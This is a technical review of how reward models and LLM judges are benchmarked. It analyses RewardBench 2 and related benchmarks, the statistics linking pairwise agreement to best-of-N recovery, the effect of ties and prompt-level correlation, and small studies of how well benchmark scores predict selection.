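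This suggests that the 40-million-pair model had adapted to JudgeBench's format. But with only 154 questions, the extra drop is roughly a dozen answers, and Wang doesn't claim to have proved contamination. His test does show why searching for shared words isn't enough to rule out contamination. A language model can easily rephrase a test prompt, and a reward model trained on the rephrased version would have seen the same question in mostly different words.

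Wang proposes keeping some benchmarks' data private. This would prevent direct copying, but the small comparison by Akhtar and colleagues gives no evidence that keeping data private delays saturation.

### How RewardBench 2 makes the test harder

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues replaced most of the reused prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, and they checked the whole set against 20 common evaluations of language models. In all but one domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest, so random guessing gets 25%.

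| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers determined the right answer | Leader's score | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Code checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6% | 89.8% |
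| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and human checks | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check of prompts with several right answers | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of the six | 1,865 | | 84.1% | |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model, trained on 26 million pairs, leads this table. Viswanathan and colleagues also give 84% as the top score in June 2026, but it is unlikely to be the record. The table leaves out the version trained on 40 million pairs, which Wang says did better. The general-purpose judges near the top, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, also date from 2025.

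Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from having to pick the right answer out of four instead of two. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right must win three comparisons to pick the right answer out of four, and if its errors are independent, it does so 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Its score falls by 17 points even though the answers are no harder to tell apart.

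Errors are unlikely to be independent, but there are firm limits on how much the format can matter. Let e be the share of comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. If its errors always fall on the same prompts, it fails on a share e of them. If no two errors ever fall on the same prompt, it fails on 3e. So

1 − 3e ≤ share of prompts with the right answer on top ≤ 1 − e

The October 2024 Skywork model got 93.8% of pairs right on RewardBench, an error rate of 6.2%. With three wrong answers per prompt instead of one, and no change in difficulty, its error rate could at most triple, so it would score between 81.4% and 93.8%. It scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, which uses that format. The extra wrong answers can therefore explain at most 12 of the 18 points it lost, and harder prompts and answers must account for the rest.

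Choosing among four answers probably lowers scores less than it would if errors were independent, because errors tend to coincide. All three comparisons involve the same right answer, so a reward model that scores it too low can prefer several wrong answers at once. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured both pairwise and four-answer accuracy on the same material. One of the best models got 70.0% of pairs right and picked the right answer out of four 49.2% of the time. With independent errors, the second figure would have been 34.3%.

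The same limits show why scores on the two benchmarks shouldn't be compared directly. A model that picks the right answer 84.1% of the time could get anywhere from 84.1% to 94.7% of pairs right. The top scores of 94% and 84% that Viswanathan and colleagues cite side by side could therefore reflect the same error rate per pair.

### Can RewardBench 2 separate its leaders?

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so its standard error is

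SE = (1/6) × √(sum over the domains of s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score in a domain and n is the number of prompts. (This is approximate for Ties, which has a different scoring rule.) For the leader, it comes to about 1.1 points. Ties, precise instruction following and maths contain only 24% of the prompts but contribute 91% of the variance, because each counts for a sixth of the average. Doubling the number of prompts in those three domains would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points. Doubling Safety and Focus, which would take twice as many new prompts, would hardly change it.

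The next four models scored 82.1%, 80.5%, 80.0% and 79.5%. If the errors of two models are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.5 points, so a gap has to be about three points to be statistically significant. The leader is therefore distinguishable from third place but not from second, and second place isn't distinguishable from fifth. The 1–3% computing error that Interconnects reported adds to this uncertainty.

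Since every model answers the same prompts, a paired comparison could be more precise. Only the prompts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. This comparison is possible for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues because a public Stanford database contains the prompt-by-prompt results of 188 models on it. The database lists the benchmark as not saturated.

The index from Akhtar and colleagues, however, is 0.73 for the top five scores on RewardBench 2, which counts as high saturation. It is 0.71 for the top five scores on the original RewardBench in October 2024. Both values are high because the index divides by √n, which treats 1,865 prompts as if there were only 43. They are nearly equal because the index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, while the two benchmarks differ in how far those scores are from the maximum.

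That distance varies widely by domain. Focus and Safety contain just over half of the prompts, and the best models get 97–98% of them right. The most room for improvement is in precise instruction following, where no model exceeds 66.3%. In maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the overall leader. A model that matched the best score in every domain would average 88.2%, so combining the strengths of existing models would raise the top score by about four points.

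### Subtle errors, realistic requests and different tastes

RM-Bench and RMB add difficulty in other ways. RM-Bench still uses pairs, but the wrong answers differ from the right ones only in small details, and it also tests whether a change of style misleads the reward model. RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios and requires reward models to pick the best of several answers. Its labels reflect the preferences of people or language models, whereas RM-Bench's labels are based on correctness.

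RMGAP measures whether a reward model can adapt to what a user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li had language models write four answers that differed in stylistic features such as formality and length, then write a prompt to suit each answer. When the task is to define armed robbery, a brief, formal answer is right for the prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is right for the prompt about a community workshop for teenagers. Every prompt also has two rephrasings, which test whether the reward model's ranking of the answers stays the same.

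Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so favoring long or formal answers in general doesn't raise a reward model's score. A model that ignored the requested style would rank the answers in the same order for every prompt. It would pick the right answer for exactly one prompt in four and get exactly half of the pairs right. The best model gets 70% of pairs right, which shows some ability to adapt to the requested style.

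| Benchmark | Task | Basis of the labels | Top score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose from a pair | Verified difference in quality | 97.8% (Wang) |
| RM-Bench | Choose from a pair | Correctness | 96% (Wang) |
| RMB | Choose from several | Human or language-model preference | 89% (Wang) |
| RewardBench 2 | Choose one of four | Mostly correctness | 84.1% (Malik and colleagues) |
| RMGAP | Choose from a pair | Fit with the requested style | 70.0% (Zhou and Li) |
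| RMGAP | Choose one of four | Fit with the requested style | 49.3% (Zhou and Li) |

Skywork's 40-million-pair model holds the top score on the first three benchmarks. It raised the record from 86% to 96% on RM-Bench and from 74% to 89% on RMB. If Wang's suspicion is right, models have more room to improve on these two benchmarks than the scores suggest.

Low scores on RMGAP are hard to interpret because nobody has established how high a reward model could score. Language models wrote and filtered the prompts and answers, and people checked a random 20% of the tasks. If two of the four answers suit a prompt about equally well, even an excellent reward model will sometimes choose the one labeled wrong.

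### Harder for whom?

Adding difficult examples to a benchmark spreads reward models' scores out again. But the differences in score depend on which examples the researchers chose, and a developer's own prompts and answers may be nothing like them.

The top model on RewardBench 2, from Skywork, leads the second, Contextual AI's judge LMUnit, by two points. The overall score is an average of six domains, and nearly all of this lead comes from precise instruction following, where Skywork's model scores 11.9 points higher. On the other five domains, the models average 87.7% and 87.6%. A developer whose users often set strict constraints on wording might do better with Skywork's model, but the benchmark gives no overall reason to prefer either model if users never set such constraints.

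How well reward models detect wrong answers also depends on where the errors come from. For more than half of the factuality prompts, Malik and colleagues told language models to insert subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble detecting errors that language models made on their own, which are the only kind in best-of-N selection. The precise instruction-following prompts are closer to best-of-N selection because all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model.

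Benchmarks can also rank the same reward models differently. Skywork's 26-million-pair series includes one model built on Llama and another on Qwen. The Llama version leads by 5.7 points on RewardBench 2, but the Qwen version leads by 2.5 points on RMGAP when choosing among four answers. Wang notes that, in Skywork's own results, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.03 with scores on PPE's human preference test. Both tests separate reward models, but scores on one barely predict scores on the other, so they can't both be a good guide to the same selection task.

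Researchers can find out which score differences matter only by using the reward models to select answers and measuring how good those answers are. Malik and colleagues did this for 113 reward models and found that higher scores on RewardBench 2 generally went with better selections. But those models ranged from weak to strong, so the finding doesn't establish that a two-point lead among the top models would improve the selected answers.

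## How much a given agreement score gains when the model selects outputs

The gain from best-of-N selection at a given agreement score depends on how much quality the reward model loses on the pairs it gets wrong. With some simple assumptions about these errors, we can use the agreement score to estimate how much of the available improvement the model is expected to recover. A model with 70% agreement recovers more than half, and going from 90% to 95% adds very little.

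### From agreement to recovery

Suppose that the quality of the answers to one prompt follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that

score = quality + noise

where the noise is also normal, averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. Let r be the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts play no part in r, although they can make a correlation computed across many prompts look much higher.

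Now take two answers at random. Scale their quality gap to have a standard deviation of 1 and call it X. The score gap, scaled the same way, is rX + √(1 − r²)Y, where Y is another standard normal variable, independent of X. Plot X and Y as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The quality gap changes sign across one line through the origin, and the score gap changes sign across a second line, at an angle θ to the first, with cos θ = r. The reward model gets the pair wrong only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which together take up 2θ of the full 2π. The agreement score A is therefore 1 − θ/π, or

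A = ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which gives r = sin(π(A − ½))

If the noise varies as much as quality does, r is 0.71 and the reward model gets 75% of pairs right.

For the recovery, let σ be the standard deviation of quality, which makes the standard deviation of the scores σ/r. Let m be the average height of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16). Then:

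- The best of N answers is on average σm better than a random one.
- The highest of N scores is on average (σ/r)m above the mean score.
- An answer whose score is s above the mean is on average only r²s better than a random answer, because part of s is noise.
- The selected answer is therefore r² × (σ/r)m = rσm better than a random one.

Recovery is the last gain divided by the first, which equals r. N cancels out, so a reward model captures the same share of the available improvement whether it selects from four answers or 1,000, although that improvement grows with N.

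| Agreement score | Recovery (r) | Recovery added by one more point of agreement | Share of the rise in score that is real (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 3.0 points | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 2.5 points | 35% |
| 80% | 81% | 1.8 points | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.0 point | 90% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.5 points | 98% |

These figures are averages over many prompts. In the ice example, the reward model ordered five of six pairs correctly. The formula gives a recovery of 87% for that score, but the model recovered nothing because its one mistake was in the worst possible place.

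As agreement approaches 100%, further increases improve selection less, because noise mostly reverses pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality. A reward model that gets 5% of pairs wrong mainly misranks such answers, and picking the second-best answer loses little quality if it is almost as good as the best. When agreement A is near 100%, the lost recovery is roughly (π²/2)(1 − A)², so halving the number of wrong pairs cuts the loss to a quarter.

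At lower agreement scores, a better reward model can save a lot of computing. Using a reward model with 70% agreement to pick from 64 answers gains 1.38 standard deviations of quality over a random pick. With 80% agreement, picking from only 16 answers gains 1.43.

### Which agreement score to use

In the formula, A is the reward model's agreement with true quality on random pairs of the answers it will select from. Published scores rarely fit this definition because benchmark pairs are often easier or harder than a developer's own, and human labels contain noise.

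Treating each annotator as another noisy scorer gives an estimate of the effect of label noise. If an annotator's impressions have a correlation of h with quality, two annotators agree at the rate ½ + arcsin(h²)/π, and the reward model agrees with an annotator at the rate ½ + arcsin(rh)/π. For InstructGPT, the 72.6% agreement between annotators gives h = 0.81, and the reward models' 72.4% agreement with annotators then gives r = 0.80. Using 72.4% in the original formula would give a recovery of 65% instead of 80%. The correction again assumes comparable pairs, and the true recovery is lower if the reward model shares its annotators' biases.

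Labels that mark answers only as right or wrong have the opposite effect. With two answers to choose from, no assumption about the noise is necessary. A correct choice gains half the quality gap compared with a random pick, and a wrong choice loses half of it, so

recovery for N = 2 is 2w − 1

where w is the agreement score with each pair weighted by its quality gap. In the normal model, a reward model with 70% agreement has a w of 79%, because it makes most of its mistakes on small gaps. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the gap is always the same size, so w is also 70% and recovery is only 40%. The same agreement score can therefore be worth considerably less on maths problems than on chat prompts.

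### Why the selected answer's score is too high

The last column of the table shows the share of the apparent improvement that is real. Suppose that answers to a prompt average 50 points for quality, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a reward model with 70% agreement selects the answer it scores highest out of 16. The selected answer's score averages about 80, but its quality averages only about 60. The score rises by about 30 points and quality by about 10, so about 35% of the rise in score is real.

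Before selection, the reward model's scores are right on average, since the noise averages zero over all 16 answers. But the answer with the highest score is usually both fairly good and helped by noise, so its score overstates its quality. The overstatement grows as more answers are generated, from about 11 points with four answers to about 20 with 16.

The reward model that picked an answer should not also grade it. It always picks the answer it scores highest, so its recovery measured by those scores would be 100% even if they were pure noise. A second scorer avoids this problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. Its individual grades will still be noisy, but their average over many prompts will show the true gain.

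Independent scorers are hard to get because developers often train reward models on the same preference data or start from the same language model. If the second scorer is as noisy as the first and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain it measures at 70% agreement will be nearly twice the true gain.

Wen and colleagues studied the same normal model and used r², the ratio of real to apparent gain, to measure overoptimization, a fall in true quality as selection or training pushes the reward model's score higher. They wrote the agreement score as an integral, judged it too complex to solve analytically and computed it numerically. The arcsine formula above solves it exactly, and their ratio is sin²(π(A − ½)). In the normal model, quality keeps rising with N however noisy the scores are, but more slowly than the scores do, so a low ratio doesn't mean that quality has fallen.

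### How well the formula fits real judges

Landesberg tested five language models as judges on about 500 chat prompts and reported each judge's within-prompt correlation and recovery. If the normal model were exact, the two values would match.

| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
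| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery and r differ by less than six points for every judge, even though real scores and reference labels are not normally distributed. Five judges on one set of prompts is limited evidence, but r seems to be a good first estimate of recovery.

Converting agreement to r is less reliable for judges because they produce many ties. In Landesberg's main test, the GPT-5 judge's agreement was 67.6% with ties excluded. The formula converts that score to a predicted recovery of 53%, but the actual recovery was 21%. Counting each tie as half right lowers the agreement score to 55.2% and the predicted recovery to 16%, which is much closer.

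The normal assumption can also fail in ways that matter more as N grows. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that a larger N is never harmful when the noise is independent and normal, whatever the distribution of quality. But when they simulated noise that was larger for bad answers, one scorer with 83% agreement picked worse answers as N increased.

### Ten reward models with known flaws

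Wen and colleagues used their ten reward models with flipped training labels to test how well the agreement score predicts selection in practice. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and were trained on about 105,000 preference pairs. Each model served in turn as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

For each of 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, every reward model picked the best of 1,280 answers. The researchers also used each reward model to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. They measured success by recovery, or its PPO equivalent, and compared it with each reward model's agreement score on RewardBench's pairs.

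| Measure | Best-of-N selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary correlation (Pearson) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average of 1/rank for the reward model with the highest agreement | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by choosing the reward model with the highest agreement score. The value would be 1 if that model always gave the best results of the nine, and 0.5 if it always came second. Choosing at random would give 0.31. The agreement score is clearly useful, but it often fails to identify the best model.

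A rank correlation of 0.75 leaves a little over 40% of the variance in the rankings unexplained, and Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar agreement scores could give quite different results. The PPO figure is less certain and may vary considerably from run to run, since an appendix gives a rank correlation of 0.48 for what appears to be the same set-up. The 90 combinations are also far from independent because they all come from the same ten models.

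Other measures hardly improved the prediction. When the researchers drew new answers and tested on one random pair per prompt, the rank correlation with best-of-N results was 0.635. Using all ten pairs from five answers per prompt raised it to 0.656. The best alternative, a rank-based statistic called the ξ correlation, reached 0.677. These gains are no larger than the variation between test sets, which was about 0.04 for single pairs.

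One alternative was to measure recovery itself on the five answers. This predicted recovery from 1,280 answers with a rank correlation of 0.666, barely better than the agreement score on the same five answers. For these reward models, a small selection test was therefore a poor substitute for a large one.

The choice of prompts mattered more. Agreement on maths prompts predicted selection on maths prompts with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with at most 0.34 for agreement on any other category. The pattern for code was similar but weaker. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning made little difference to best-of-N predictions. A developer with a limited budget for labels would therefore do well to spend it on prompts from the category where the model will select outputs. For the same total number of answers, adding answers per prompt also tended to help more than adding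 prompts, but this advantage shrank as the test set grew.

Wen and colleagues also compared their results with the normal model and found cases that don't fit it. When the reference was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, quality hardly fell as selection grew stronger, roughly as the normal model predicts. But when they used the reward model trained with 15% of labels flipped as the reference, quality eventually declined for nearly all the other reward models, including some with agreement scores similar to those in the first case. Independent normal noise never produces a decline, so some of the errors must have been concentrated among the highest-scored answers.

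In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues call accuracy "useful but limited". Their own study is limited because they created differences between reward models mainly by flipping labels at random, while real reward models also differ in their training data, size and biases. In a smaller test, they had existing reward models pick the best of 32 answers and used GPT-4o to grade the picks. Higher RewardBench scores again went with better results, but models with similar scores again had varying results.

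### RewardBench 2's test of 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test on real tasks and found a stronger relationship. They took prompts from seven existing tests of language models, covering maths, coding, reasoning, factual questions, instruction-following and chat, and generated 16 answers to each with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers scored the picks as if they were the language model's only answers. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

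Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with how well reward models selected outputs. Scores in the maths domain predicted selection particularly well on maths and coding tasks. The relationship between benchmark scores and selection was weaker for two of the seven tasks, IFEval (following precise instructions) and PopQA (factual questions about often obscure subjects). Results on these two tasks were also less related to results on the other five, so part of the problem is that no general score could predict all seven well.

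The choice of language model probably strengthened the correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that good and bad reward models got similar results. That was a sensible reason to use a weaker model, but if a developer's language model already answers most prompts correctly, the choice of reward model may matter less than the experiment suggests, at least on tasks of this difficulty.

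### Why the correlation drops among the best models

The 113 reward models also covered a very wide range of quality. The researchers had trained some on flipped preferences, and one of these scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Any reasonable benchmark would score such a model below a good one, and a few such easy distinctions can produce a high correlation. Developers, however, usually choose between models that are all fairly good.

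The size of the effect can be calculated. Suppose that selection results rise in a straight line with benchmark scores, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If R is the correlation over the full range, and u is the spread of benchmark scores in a shortlist divided by the spread over the full range, the correlation within the shortlist is

Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

With R = 0.87, the correlation falls to 0.66 in a shortlist with half the spread and to 0.40 in one with a quarter of the spread. The benchmark is as accurate as before, but the differences within the shortlist are smaller relative to the scatter.

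Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 of their reward models. The correlation between the two scores is 0.92 across all 17. Across the 12 that scored at least 59% on the benchmark, it is 0.49, close to the 0.52 that the formula predicts, but with only 12 models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score highest of the 12 on both measures, and the correlation among the other nine is slightly negative.

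The rankings reverse for two of those nine. One scored higher on RewardBench 2 (66.7% against 60.0%), but its picks averaged lower on the seven tasks (50.0% against 53.6%). Both started from the same language model and differed mainly in their preference data. The one with the better picks was trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from the language model that generated the 16 candidates. Training on that model's answers may have helped it choose between the candidates.

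As a rough estimate from these 12 models, each extra point on RewardBench 2 goes with an average of 0.22 more points in the selection results, so a two-point lead predicts a gain of about 0.4 points. The scatter around this trend is about 2 points. If that holds for other good models, a model with a two-point lead over another would be the better selector about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

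Wen and colleagues saw a similar drop. When they compared reward models trained on different amounts of data, agreement scores correlated much less with best-of-N results than when they compared models of different sizes. They suggest that the agreement scores in the first group were too similar.

### Results from 2026

Some newer studies are closer to the choice a developer actually faces. *R-Align* (2026) covers judges that explain their decisions, with agreement scores mostly between 73% and 76% on the HelpSteer3 dataset. It reports a correlation of only 0.37 between those scores and the quality of language models trained with the judges, and 0.38 when the agreement scores come from RewardBench 2. The study measures the results of training rather than selection, but such a narrow range of scores would weaken the correlation with either. In 2024, Frick and colleagues also studied training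 and found that plain agreement with human preferences was the best predictor among the metrics they tried.

Studies of selection itself give mixed results, partly because they are small:

- In counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. Its p-value of 0.067 implies about nine reward models. The study measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reference reply, which may undervalue good replies that take a different approach.
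- For answers tailored to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two others. The values fit a comparison of only six reward models, for which even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.
- For image captions, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a few small scorers at picking from 16 candidates and at judging benchmark pairs, and concluded that "the best ranker is the worst recent judge".

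The agreement score is better for predicting when selection will go wrong, which is easier. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. They used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. The limit clearly improved the picks in only nine of 130 checks. Low agreement identified those cases with a score of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. A measure designed for this purpose, based on the top eighth of scores, got 0.98, but the difference could be due to chance.

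## Ties and weak ranking among answers to the same prompt

Recovery depends on how closely scores follow quality among the answers to a single prompt. But developers often check a judge by computing one correlation across all prompts and answers, which can be high even if the scores don't distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Judges also give many answers the same score, so best-of-N selection has to choose among the tied answers at random.

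### Prompt averages and remainders

Suppose that a judge rates two answers to an easy prompt and two answers to a hard one.

| Answer | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 0.90 | 80 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 0.80 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 0.20 | 30 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95. But on both prompts the judge scores the worse answer higher, so best-of-N selection would pick the wrong one each time. The correlation is high only because answers to the easy prompt are much better than answers to the hard one and also score higher.

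The two effects can be separated by writing each score S and each quality O as the average for its prompt plus a remainder:

S = S̄ + s and O = Ō + o

The remainders average zero within every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages, and the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(S, O) = Cov(S̄, Ō) + Cov(s, o)

Let b_S and b_O be the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that come from differences between prompts. Dividing by the standard deviations of S and O gives

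overall correlation = r_between × √(b_S × b_O) + r_within × √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_O))

In the example, both shares are 97.3%. The prompt averages have a correlation of 1 (r_between) and the remainders have a correlation of −1 (r_within), so the overall correlation is 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95.

Only the remainders matter for selection, because subtracting a prompt's average from all of its scores doesn't change which answer ranks first. In Landesberg's main test, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. These shares give r_between a weight of 0.77 in the formula and r_within a weight of 0.22. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so ranking within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The overall correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge had scored the answers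 to each prompt at random around the same averages, and would have risen only to 0.63 if its remainders had matched quality perfectly.

An overall correlation can also make a good reward model look bad. If the arbitrary amount f(x) in its scores varies widely from prompt to prompt, the correlation can be near zero even when the reward model ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly.

Weak ranking within prompts matters much less for comparing whole systems, however, because errors on individual answers largely average out over thousands of prompts. This averaging doesn't help a developer who selects one answer per prompt. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a cheap judge to compare five versions of a language-model system on 4,961 prompts. After they adjusted its scores to fit reference labels for 5% of the data, the judge put 99% of pairs of systems in the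 right order.

The same kind of adjustment does little to improve selection. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer on top, except where it creates or breaks ties. When Landesberg applied one to five judges, their overall correlations rose by an average of 23%, but average recovery fell by 0.3 points.

### What agreement on pairs adds and what it misses

The agreement score avoids the problem of prompt averages because it compares answers to the same prompt, but easy pairs can still inflate it. In Landesberg's test, adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt inflated agreement and also raised recovery from 21% to 67%. Recovery rose because the judge got credit for avoiding the bad answer, not because it chose better among the good ones. It correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that contained a bad answer.

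Leaving ties out made the inflation worse. With five answers per prompt, four of the ten pairs contain the bad answer, and these are the easy ones to rank. The judge gave many of the good answers equal scores, so excluding ties raised the easy pairs' share to about two-thirds.

Some pairwise figures come from comparing answers to different prompts. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a public sample of the data from Landesberg and Narayan's project and formed 111,400 pairs from 480 answers by one system. Excluding ties, the judge ordered 73.6% of the pairs correctly. Because these answers respond to different prompts, the figure partly measures whether the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

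A better measure for selection counts each tie as half right, because choosing at random between two answers finds the better one half the time. If t is the tie rate and p is the agreement score on the remaining pairs, then

tie-aware agreement = ½t + (1 − t)p

In Landesberg's main test, 66.5% of pairs were tied, so a judge could not exceed 67% on this measure even if it ordered every untied pair correctly.

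### How scores bunch together on a bounded scale

A reward model trained to output a number has no maximum score, so it can always score one excellent answer above another. A judge that rates answers from 0 to 100 cannot score above 100, and in practice its scores cluster well below that. In Sood's sample, where scores are rescaled to 0–1, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 and another 25% were higher. Only 48% of the reference labels were 0.85 or higher.

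How often a judge gives tied scores depends less on how many different scores it uses than on how evenly it uses them. A judge that used 20 values equally often would tie two independently rated answers 5% of the time. If 61% of its scores are the same, that one value alone produces ties on 37% of pairs (0.61²).

Answers to the same prompt tie even more often, because they tend to be similar. Sood found 49 such pairs in the public sample. The judge tied 12 of the 14 pairs in which the same system had written both answers, 9 of the 15 in which the second system had different instructions, and 2 of the 20 in which the second answer was deliberately unhelpful. Some of these ties may be correct, since two answers can be equally good.

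Other ties include an answer that is clearly better than the rest. If a judge gives its top score to all of the four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the pick is random and has an average quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer, so recovery is 0%. The judge may be right that all four answers are good, but its scores don't help choose between them.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

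Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four reasonable answers to each. Two came from the same version of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5, the judge named in the preprint, rated each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
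|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | not given |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23–0.30 |
| Pairs with equal scores | 66.5% | not given |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9–23.3% |
| Best answer picked (25% by chance) | 31.6% | 30.9–32.3% |

The tie rate for pairs understates the problem, because selection requires picking one answer. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. If the single best answer is among those tied, choosing among them at random finds it at most half the time.

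Ties explain only part of the low recovery. In the normal model, which has no ties, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 gives a recovery of 27%. Ties and other departures from the model therefore lower recovery by about six points, while the weak correlation accounts for most of the shortfall from 100%. The two causes overlap because giving several answers the same score also weakens the correlation.

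Landesberg rounded the judge's scores to 20 levels to test whether coarse scoring was the cause. On the 3,741 prompts tested, recovery was 20.7% both before and after rounding. Landesberg concludes that coarse scoring isn't the whole cause, but this test is weak evidence because the judge's scores already took only about 20 different values.

The same preprint includes a more informative test, a simulation that held the amount of noise fixed. Rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, and rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%. So 20 levels can be enough if the scores are well spread out. They evidently were in the simulation, since rounding to 20 levels lowered tie-aware agreement by only 0.2 points. Recovery could fall much more with a real judge that gives most answers the same few scores.

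### Doubts about the judge and the labels

Landesberg, the sole author of the preprint, took its reference labels from the earlier project and doesn't explain who or what produced them. Landesberg and Narayan say that GPT-5 supplied the labels in that project. The *Causal Judge Evaluation* software page also lists GPT-5 as their source, with the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The labels are therefore probably a language model's ratings, not human votes.

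The two papers name the same version of GPT-5, one as the source of the labels and the other as the judge. If both are right, the main test compared GPT-5 with itself, and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would be surprisingly low. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's ratings had a recovery of 79.8%. One possible explanation is that the scores in the main test came from GPT-4.1-nano, but neither paper confirms this. While the judge's identity is uncertain, the 21% recovery is not good evidence of how well GPT-5 selects answers. It still shows how far an overall correlation can differ from success in selection, whichever model produced the scores.

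The answers also came from several systems, but Landesberg's small pilot with answers from a single model showed a similar pattern. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and the recovery was only 2.2%.

Landesberg's test on 512 maths problems from the PPE benchmark judged answers by correctness, which avoids the doubts about the labels. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness, so prompt averages could inflate the overall correlation less. As expected, the overall and within-prompt correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Recovery was 30%.

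### Which measure ranks judges correctly?

For each of the five other judges Landesberg tested, the overall correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 higher than the within-prompt correlation. The table lists their recoveries alongside other measures, including tie-aware agreement, estimated from the formula above.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Tie rate | Agreement without ties | Tie-aware agreement | Recovery |
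|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest agreement when ties are excluded, but GPT-5.2 recovers far more because it gives ties less than half as often. The five judges rank in the same order by tie-aware agreement as they do by recovery.

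The overall correlation, which Landesberg warns against, does so too. All five judges rated the same answers, so differences between prompts affected them in similar ways. An overall correlation can therefore still help a developer choose between judges tested on the same data, even though it greatly overstates how well any of them selects answers.

### Asking the judge to compare answers directly

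A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one when it reads them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs with the judge from the main test, allowing a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable.

| Measure | Answers rated separately | Answers compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
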